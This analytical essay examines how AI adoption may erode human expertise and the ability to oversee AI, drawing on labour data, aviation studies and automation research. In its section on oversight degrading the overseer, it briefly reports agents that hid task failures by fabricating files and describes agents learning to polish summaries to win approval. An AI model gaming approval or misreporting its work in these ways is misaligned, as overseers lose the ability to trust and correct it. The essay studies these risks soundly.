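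This is a good objection to a model with only one generation. However, an experienced surgeon can teach only because she spent decades operating, and she will eventually retire. If her students learn less than she did, fewer surgeons will be able to teach as she does in thirty years. Robbins's solution therefore depends on a continuing supply of experts.

### Where senior staff come from

Firms have traditionally trained experts by giving juniors routine work. A junior lawyer who checks hundreds of contracts earns money for the firm while learning what a bad clause looks like. If AI checks the contracts, the firm may see no reason to hire her.

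Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's single-worker model to a firm in which juniors do work that follows written rules and seniors do work that needs judgement. In the main scenario, AI makes juniors 49% more productive and seniors 19%, so the firm cuts junior jobs first. The number of juniors is lowest in 2027, at 19% below its 2022 level. As AI then handles more of the seniors' tasks, the firm moves those tasks to juniors using AI, who cost less. By 2035 it has almost as many juniors as in 2022.

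But those juniors are much less likely to become seniors. The supply of new seniors depends on the number of juniors, how much of their work they do without AI, and how much of the firm's work AI can't do. By 2035 these are at about 96%, 43% and 87% of their 2022 levels, so the supply is 36% of what it was (0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87). Most of the loss comes from juniors handing their work to AI. A government that looked only at junior employment would see a recovery and miss the fall in new seniors.

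For a team that had ten seniors and about fourteen juniors, the annual wage bill falls from €1.74 million to €1.38 million by 2035. The work left undone for lack of seniors is worth only about €26,000 that year, or 1.5% of the total. By 2050 it is 9%, and the firm can't fix this quickly because bringing an average junior up to senior level already takes 9 years in 2035, up from 4.9 in 2022. If the firm instead gave juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't do, to do unaided, it would lose 4.1% of its output in 2035 but only 4.7% in 2050. A manager whose bonus depends on the next three years would have little reason to do this.

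These figures aren't forecasts, because Catrinescu had to assume the most important rates, including how fast AI learns senior tasks. The 2027 date follows from an assumed speed of adoption. In the model, firms already need 17 to 31% fewer seniors by mid-2026, whereas American payroll data show senior employment flat or rising. Only unaided practice counts as training in the model. Catrinescu accepts that juniors who use AI and deal with the consequences of its mistakes may learn the judgement they need, and leaves that question open.

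Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's experts get a lot out of AI because they spent years learning to recognise wrong answers before AI existed, and that the gains may shrink as they retire. It calls the boom partly "a transfer from the future to the present". Some studies find that novices gain most from AI, which seems to contradict this, but the essay argues that those studies cover routine work, where a good answer already exists somewhere. In an experiment it cites, consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task the AI couldn't solve, because they followed its confident mistakes.

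No single firm can easily solve this problem, because a firm that pays to train juniors may lose them to rivals. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer conjectures, without presenting data, that something similar has already happened in Britain's skilled trades, where employers had less reason to train workers who could easily move elsewhere.

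The Brookings argument depends on two predictions. The first is that most people will keep using AI to get answers. The essay accepts that AI could be an excellent tutor but says students rarely choose to use it as one. The second is that AI won't be able to do the work of today's senior workers by the time they retire. This is a risky prediction over twenty years, given how quickly AI has improved. If it is wrong, a shortage of senior workers may reduce output only slightly, and the harm will be that few people can judge the AI's work.

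### Fewer openings and fewer students

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence that young people are getting fewer chances to learn. It uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

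Firms cut their employment of young people mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where AI complements workers. We would expect both findings if AI were replacing the work that used to train beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the groups were diverging before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. Other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

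Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, though total employment hadn't discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy or some other factor contributed. Some employers are increasing entry-level hiring. Catrinescu notes that IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its future senior staff.

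Fewer young people are also preparing for some of these careers. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, it fell by 18% and graduate enrolment fell by 27%. Business Standard reported these figures in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Students may be responding to AI or to the shortage of entry-level jobs. Some of the fall may also be a correction, because the field had been growing unusually fast.

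Mathematics may have a similar problem. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, and those who said they were less likely to stay may not actually leave.

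The payroll, French and Canadian studies measure employment or hiring, the enrolment figures count students, and the survey records what people expect to do. None of them tested anyone's skill. A smaller group of young programmers could be as good as earlier ones, or better if the least interested have gone elsewhere. Any damage would show up years later as a shortage of people who can do senior work. To detect it sooner, researchers could give the same unaided test to people who have five years' experience in 2026 and to those who have five years' experience in 2031, and record the size of each group.

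### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

Organisations can lose skills without AI. Until 1989, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for some American nuclear warheads. The government needed more of it when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The problem cost the agency an extra $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

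Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* reported in 2009 that engineers had repeated the old process but the material still wasn't right. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the final product needed, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or told anyone.

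The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi anticipated this kind of loss in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents don't contain, such as a potter's feel for wet clay. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who had developed their judgement by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped passing on this judgement for a generation, people could still build nuclear weapons, but would partly have to reinvent them.

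Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies and still took about four years to test a copy. Missing tacit knowledge explains only part of that delay, because the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and obtain uranium. Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, is clearer evidence of the role of tacit knowledge, since the United States had already made it and had the industry to make it again. The case also shows that a lost skill can be recovered if someone is willing to pay for the work. The engineers who recovered it came to understand the material better than the people who first made it.

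### Whether AI could preserve know-how

AI can already preserve some of what experts know. The assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their methods to new agents. That worked because the agents did nearly all their work in writing. Much of a nurse's or a welder's skill leaves no written record, though cameras and sensors could capture more of it.

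Catrinescu suggests that firms record what seniors change when they correct an AI's work, and why they reject some of its proposals, but thinks most firms throw these records away. Seniors may also be reluctant to share this information, since they would be training a replacement.

An AI that interviewed the retiring Fogbank workers would have missed the impurity, because none of them knew it was important. An AI with chemical measurements of every batch might have linked the impurity to good batches, but only if some batches lacked it for comparison. If every batch had contained it, engineers would have had to make a batch without it to learn that it was necessary.

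Even a complete record goes out of date. Catrinescu assumes that 3% of a firm's recorded know-how becomes obsolete each year as products, rules and customers change. At that rate, half of it is obsolete after about 23 years unless someone who still does the work updates it. An organisation can check its records by asking people who have never done the job to make a usable batch with the records and any AI trained on them. Repeating this check every few years would also train some of the people who could later update the records.

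## What human oversight requires of the overseer

An employer can quickly appoint someone to oversee an AI system, but the skill to do it well may take years to learn, and supervising the system may not maintain that skill.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions, and ineffective if she fails any of them:

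- Causal power means that she can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does a workplace that ignores her objections.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control means that she can pay attention, make a decision and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could concentrate on it.
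- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use the position to mark down the applicants it ranks highly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, an overseer who couldn't have recognised an error isn't morally to blame for approving it, even if she signed the form.

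Skill loss mainly damages an overseer's epistemic access. A doctor who knows a disease less well is less likely to notice when a system has misdiagnosed it. Skill loss can also reduce causal power, because a pilot who can switch off the autopilot but can't fly the aircraft has no useful alternative to it. It needn't change an overseer's intentions, but it may affect whether she acts on them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output pass if they don't think they could justify the override. An overseer who has lost confidence in her own judgement will often doubt that she could.

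How much skill an overseer needs depends on the job. A factory worker who monitors a robot arm and holds a stop button needs to recognise that the arm is about to hit someone, and people don't forget how to do that. A doctor who approves radiation plans needs to know far more, and can lose some of that knowledge without noticing.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained how automation undermines the people who supervise it, writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. She observed that designers often think of human operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

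Taking over control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings above and below the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for several years may perform like a beginner again. If the output swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged a correction. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and by then they are out of practice.

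Operators also need to understand the process, and Bainbridge thought this understanding develops only when people use it and see the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have. Operators must also know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who takes over because of an alarm cannot do.

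Watching the system is also hard because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

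A firm installs an automatic system because the system makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

### The argument in premises

Her account supports a more general argument about skill and oversight:

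1. An overseer has to be able to judge a system's output without relying on the system.
2. People need practice at a task to keep that judgement.
3. Automation takes the practice away.
4. Automation therefore weakens the oversight of automated systems, unless overseers get practice in some other way.

Each premise has exceptions. A separate instrument or calculation can sometimes replace the overseer's judgment. Some skills may last for years without practice. Automation doesn't remove all practice if the overseer still does the task, as when a radiologist reads each scan before looking at the AI's score.

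The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where the skill fades quickly, the overseer seldom uses it, and there is no independent check. Aviation is a good place to look for such tasks because airline pilots have worked with advanced automation for decades and researchers can test them in realistic simulators.

### Which flying skills lasted

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours. Each pilot spent about five hours at a NASA simulator, flying with different amounts of automation. A second pilot followed their instructions but didn't point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

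The pilots were still fairly good at reading instruments and handling the controls, although only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot, the automatic throttle or the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer. While arriving at an airport, they strayed from their assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions without the autopilot or flight director, compared with 1 of 48 with full automation, a difference that could be due to chance. Partial automation sometimes gave worse results than almost none. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while steering by hand with the flight director, but only 2 of 32 without it.

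The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. All 16 had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it, because a flight computer now does most of the navigating. Without the computer, only one pilot got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Fifteen could still tune in a beacon. The pilots mostly went wrong because they didn't check the chart, work out where they were or decide what to do next.

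Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly turning off the system that normally warns pilots about them.

| Fault | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true altitude | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their assigned altitude |
| Compass heading was wrong | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 15 of 16 | 15 came close to stalling |

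Nearly every pilot noticed and reported each fault, but many didn't work out what was wrong or respond in time to avoid the consequences. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, and the other half 4 to 13 times. An overseer may therefore pass a test of noticing errors and still be unable to deal with them.

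The experiment can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test before they began using automation, and there was no comparison group who had flown without it. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe, is better evidence that disuse is to blame. Mengelkoch's team trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. The second premise therefore seems to hold for the kind of judgement that overseers need most.

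However, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest the training may have covered only a few familiar faults. If so, practice has to include unfamiliar problems to be of much use to an overseer.

About every two minutes, the pilots also reported what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their skills by closely following what the computer does. If so, careful monitoring is itself a form of practice, which would weaken the third premise. But easily distracted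 people may make more mistakes however they have spent their careers, and Casner and colleagues also cite evidence that people struggle to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at cruising altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within a minute it was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It then stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

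The false readings lasted about a minute at most. The aircraft responded normally to the crew's inputs until it left its safe range. French accident investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood that it had stalled. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew had causal power at the start and surely the right intentions, but lacked epistemic access.

The investigators found that neither co-pilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. Ordinary airline work didn't make up for this, because pilots don't normally fly by hand at cruising altitude. As far as the accident is evidence about skill, it is therefore closer to never-skilling than to the loss of a skill the pilots once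 had.

A better-prepared crew would have had a better chance, but training wasn't the only problem. The pilots were startled and coordinated badly, and neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Some of the information in the cockpit was also misleading, even for a skilled pilot. The stall warning later stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled, and the flight director sometimes indicated that the pilots should keep the nose up.

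In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, the judges held that Airbus had underestimated the problems with the sensors, that Air France had failed to provide training, and that the crew hadn't been prepared well enough for such a complex failure. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

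### Failures that more skill would not prevent

Overseers can miss errors they have the skill to catch, partly because of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system works well, because people then have good reason to spend their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may become careless. Seeing the system's answer first can also influence how people read the evidence. For example, a judge who has seen a defendant's high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it.

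An inattentive overseer may not consider the system's answer at all. Job design can make inattention better or worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends stimulating work and some autonomy, partly to help overseers stay attentive. Even an attentive overseer can be overloaded by having too little time or too much to read.

An employer can separate these causes by testing the same person under different conditions. Suppose a claims reviewer catches only 50 of 100 errors that her employer has planted in an AI system's decisions. When she is rested, has plenty of time and can't see the AI's answers, she judges 90 of 100 similar cases correctly, so most of her skill is intact. The employer then adds conditions one at a time, and her score drops to 75 when she can see the AI's answers, to 65 in the third hour of a session and to 50 when she has only a minute per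 case. Automation bias then accounts for 15 points of the shortfall, inattention for 10 and overload for 15, although the exact split could depend on the order in which the employer adds the conditions. If she had scored only 55 under the best conditions, lost or missing skill would be the main problem.

The distinction affects what an employer should do, because extra practice won't help much if the reviewer has one minute for a case that takes ten, and a lighter workload won't help if she no longer knows what a bad claim looks like. It also helps in interpreting the medical evidence. The Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas in examinations without AI, so they can't have missed them by accepting a wrong answer from it.

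The causes can still reinforce one another. A reviewer who accepts the AI's answers because she is short of time also loses practice, so she may do worse even when she has more time.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent wants it to finish her task, and she also has to decide whether each step is safe. She approves one permission request after another until she hardly reads them. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can review them. Approving this work gives her little practice at doing it herself.

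In research on how experienced developers supervise coding agents, the developers took shortcuts. They assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, because developers may learn which kinds of action go wrong and concentrate on checking those.

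Bainbridge's half-hour limit makes plausible the part of Mitchell and colleagues' claim that people get worse at supervising over a long session. The evidence for a lasting loss is weaker. It would have to come from tests of overseers' unaided performance, but Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on studies of people who used AI for their own tasks. One of these, the essay-writing study with brain recordings, doesn't establish lasting harm.

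They also describe how careless approval could make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may count an approved action as a success. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 90% of an agent's sound plans and 20% of its flawed ones. If the agent learns from her approvals, fixing a flawed plan raises its chance of approval by 70 percentage points. After months of routine requests, she approves 95% of sound plans and 85% of flawed ones, so fixing a plan adds only 10 points. If a confident, easily skimmed summary adds 12 points, the agent gains more by polishing the summary than by fixing the plan. Future summaries would then be even harder to scrutinise.

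This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and approval no longer reflects careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop but don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent. Developers can weaken the loop by training on something other than approval, such as whether the finished work passes independent tests. Agents may also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid this from their users, for example by fabricating files.

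### AI companies that rely on AI-written work

The companies that build AI now depend on it for much of their own work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Chinese financial news report *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026) attributes these figures to a securities filing.

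If reviewing one engineer's code from one day took half an hour in 2024, reviewing what an engineer now produces in a day would take more than 22 hours with the same care. More code doesn't always mean more to understand, since some of it may be repetitive or easy to test. But engineers can't read everything as closely as they once could, so they have to choose what to read and rely on tests or other AI systems to check the rest.

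Anthropic's staff raised the problem of supervision when they used Claude much less than they later did. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. They estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Some worried about losing skills (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the study, describes a "supervision paradox" in which people need deep technical skills to oversee AI but may lose them by relying on it too much. The study recorded what employees thought and did but didn't test how well they could program or find errors without Claude.

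Skill loss at an AI company could affect more than its own software. Suppose Claude writes a program that tests whether the next model deceives its users, and a mistake makes the program skip the hardest cases, so the new model looks more honest than it is. An engineer who can't follow the program may accept the result, and the company may release the model partly because of that result.

However, engineers don't need to keep every skill they once used. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. An engineer who has forgotten the details of a programming language may still know what a safety test should measure and notice when its results look implausible. Chin and colleagues also describe control as a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A company that can shut down any of its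 models can still intervene, but the shutdown is useful only if its staff can tell when they need it.

AI is also moving into the higher-level work. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people hand over the design and interpretation of experiments as well as the code, they will get less practice at the judgement that was supposed to make up for their weaker programming.

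### When checking is easier than doing

For some tasks, people can check an answer without being able to produce it, so the first premise is false for those tasks. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 and 97 are right. The proof assistant Lean lets people check proofs that nobody yet understands. Someone who has lost the skill of solving such problems can still reject a wrong solution.

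Most professional work has some parts with an exact standard of success and other parts without one.

| Work | What a computer can check exactly | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Software | Whether it passes a set of tests | Whether the tests cover what users will do |
| Radiation treatment plan | Whether each organ's calculated dose is within a limit | Whether the plan is the best compromise for this patient |
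| AI safety experiment | Whether the calculations are correct | Whether the experiment measures the danger |

The objection is therefore strongest for proofs and calculations, fairly strong for software with thorough tests, and weak for a safety experiment whose main weakness may be that it was designed to answer the wrong question. An overseer who sees that every exact check has passed may also forget that the inexact checks still have to be done.

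Checking work can be a separate skill from doing it, and people may be able to keep that skill by practising checking. An editor can spot a weak argument without being able to write the book. But many people learn to recognise mistakes by making and fixing their own. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used an AI assistant trailed the others most on questions about finding errors. People who have only reviewed AI's work might become good reviewers if they regularly learned which of their judgements were wrong. Such feedback is easy to arrange when a computer can mark the answers, but much harder when the consequences take years to appear.

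### AI that checks AI

AI systems can help people oversee other AI systems by reading far more than a person could and picking out what deserves attention. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The system proceeds on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In tests on certain tasks, the human and the system together were more accurate when the person had to choose from this set.

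Having the system handle the easy cases and leave only the difficult ones to a person is a sensible use of her time, but it recreates Bainbridge's problem. She misses the routine work that might have prepared her for the difficult cases. An overseer who already has the skill may do very well at first, but her successor may not.

A second AI can also check the first one's work or explain it. This helps most when the two systems make different mistakes and a test can settle their disagreements. If both make the same mistake, there may be no disagreement to alert the overseer. If they disagree about whether a program crashes, someone can run it, but if they disagree about whether a research plan is too dangerous, the overseer has to decide, and an articulate explanation from either system may mislead her. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely study them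 closely and that they can increase trust when it isn't deserved.

### When better systems need less oversight

A better-aligned system, meaning one that more reliably does what people intend, needs fewer corrections, so it may be safer even with a much less capable overseer. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors in every 10,000 decisions and a skilled overseer catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A new system makes only 10 errors in the same number of decisions, but the overseer has lost her skill and catches none. Ten errors now get through, half as many as before, because the drop in the system's errors outweighs the loss of her skill.

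The comparison assumes that the remaining errors are no more harmful than the earlier ones. A system that stops making small mistakes but occasionally makes a disastrous one could be worse overall. In that case a skilled overseer would be worth keeping even if she rarely had anything to do.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that future systems will be aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary. They add that training on people's preferences may not produce such systems, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. This tendency is a good reason not to treat high approval ratings as proof of alignment, but the argument doesn't apply to improvements that developers can measure in other ways.

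Someone also has to know that the new system makes only 10 errors. A computer can count errors in arithmetic or formal proofs. For medical advice or research decisions, the count depends on people who can recognise an error, though some outcomes eventually show who was right. If those people miss half the errors, they will report 5 instead of 10. If their skills decline every year, the reported error rate will keep falling even though the system hasn't improved.

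## Ways to keep people able to judge AI work

No organisation can keep every skill that AI takes over, because practice takes time away from other work. A skill is most worth keeping if losing it would make an AI failure much more harmful, if relearning it would take a long time, or if people use it to check the AI. The table applies these criteria to a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to plan radiation treatment and write letters.

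| Skill | Harm if the AI fails | Time to rebuild | Needed to check the AI? | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an unsafe plan | Injury or death | Years | Yes | Everyone who approves plans |
| Making a plan by hand | Delayed treatment | Months | Partly | Enough planners to cover an outage |
| Writing appointment letters | Inconvenience | Days | Hardly | Nobody in particular |

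The first two skills may be hard to separate. If people learn to recognize bad plans by making plans themselves, everyone who approves plans will need some practice at planning without AI.

Managers should test people before deciding what they need to practise, because the skill that seems most at risk may be fairly safe. In a study by Casner and colleagues, for example, airline pilots still handled the controls fairly well but struggled to work out where they were.

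How long it takes to rebuild a skill also depends on what an organisation has kept. In simulations by Park and colleagues, recovery from almost no skill took about 78 time units when people had very little capacity to relearn, and 28 when they had much more. They conclude that policy should support training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

### Practice and testing without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that an organisation always has people who understand the work. This is one of more than twenty measures in their paper. They took most of these from earlier research on automation and software design, and ran no trials of their own.

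Practising without AI on live cases can harm patients. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists found 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women without AI than with it. If a programme that screens 100,000 women had radiologists read a tenth of the mammograms without AI, it would find about 14 fewer cancers (10,000 × 1.4 ÷ 1,000). A hospital can avoid this by having radiologists practise on old scans whose outcomes it already knows, though it would still have to pay for their time. Radiologists would quickly learn which scans they had misread, and the hospital could measure their unaided performance.

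Nobody knows how much practice people need. Park and colleagues give some figures, but these come from simulated people using an AI with 90% of a human expert's ability.

| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Average skill (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues write that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than having no rule, and elsewhere that it preserves most of people's capability. Their simulated people ended up with 0.305 of full skill under the rule and 0.159 without it, so the first claim is correct but the second is wrong. By Caosun and Aral's simpler equation, someone who did only a fifth of her work herself would keep a fifth of her skill. Real workers could do better or worse than either model predicts.

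Some evidence from pilots suggests that long experience can't replace recent practice. A 2024 paper on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, quotes research by Haslbeck and Hoermann that compared short-haul and long-haul pilots. The short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more accurate approaches, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Among long-haul pilots, total flying time beyond 2,000 or 3,000 hours seemed to matter less than daily practice and the time since flight school.

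### What aviation regulators ask of airlines

For more than a decade, regulators have urged airlines to provide such practice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a 2013 safety alert from the American aviation regulator, reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that constant use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce manual skills. A second alert, the FAA's *SAFO 17007* (2017), gives more detail on what pilots should learn, including how the instrument displays change as pilots switch between levels of automation. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at least periodically for an entire departure and arrival. According to Werfelman (2017), crews should decide when to fly by hand by considering what could go wrong.

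Pilots who practice flying by hand on passenger flights have less attention for everything else. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess the risks of such practice and set their policies accordingly. Simulator practice avoids the danger but takes pilots away from paid flights.

The guidance on routine hand flying isn't binding. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) describes its contents as recommended practices. In Europe, EASA's *SIB 2013-05R1* (2013) says that operators "are encouraged to consider" emphasising manual flying, and that the concern doesn't warrant a safety directive.

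Other aviation rules are binding. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and must pass regular proficiency checks. Since 2019 airlines have also had to train them to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the problem the crew of Air France 447 faced. But no rule sets a minimum amount of hand flying between take-off and landing on ordinary flights.

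### Thinking before seeing the answer

People who have kept a skill may still not use it once an AI has given them an answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers write down their own view first, which also gives employers a record to audit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other forms of cognitive forcing, design steps that make users think before they accept an answer.

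Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. The researchers compared three forcing designs with two designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. In the first forcing design, participants made a choice, saw the suggestion and could then change their minds. In the second they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

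| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. People without AI still did much better on those questions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people record their own view over a simple delay.

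Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing. This implies that people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% accuracy compared with 72%. The designs are therefore worth using mainly where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one.

Participants found the cognitive forcing designs more complex than the immediate suggestions. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On average, they rated their liking for cognitive forcing at 3.62 out of 5 and for immediate suggestions at 3.78, a small difference that could easily be chance.

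Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers in which both ingredients were the best choice rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. For other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient, so the benefits may be less unequal than the first comparison suggests.

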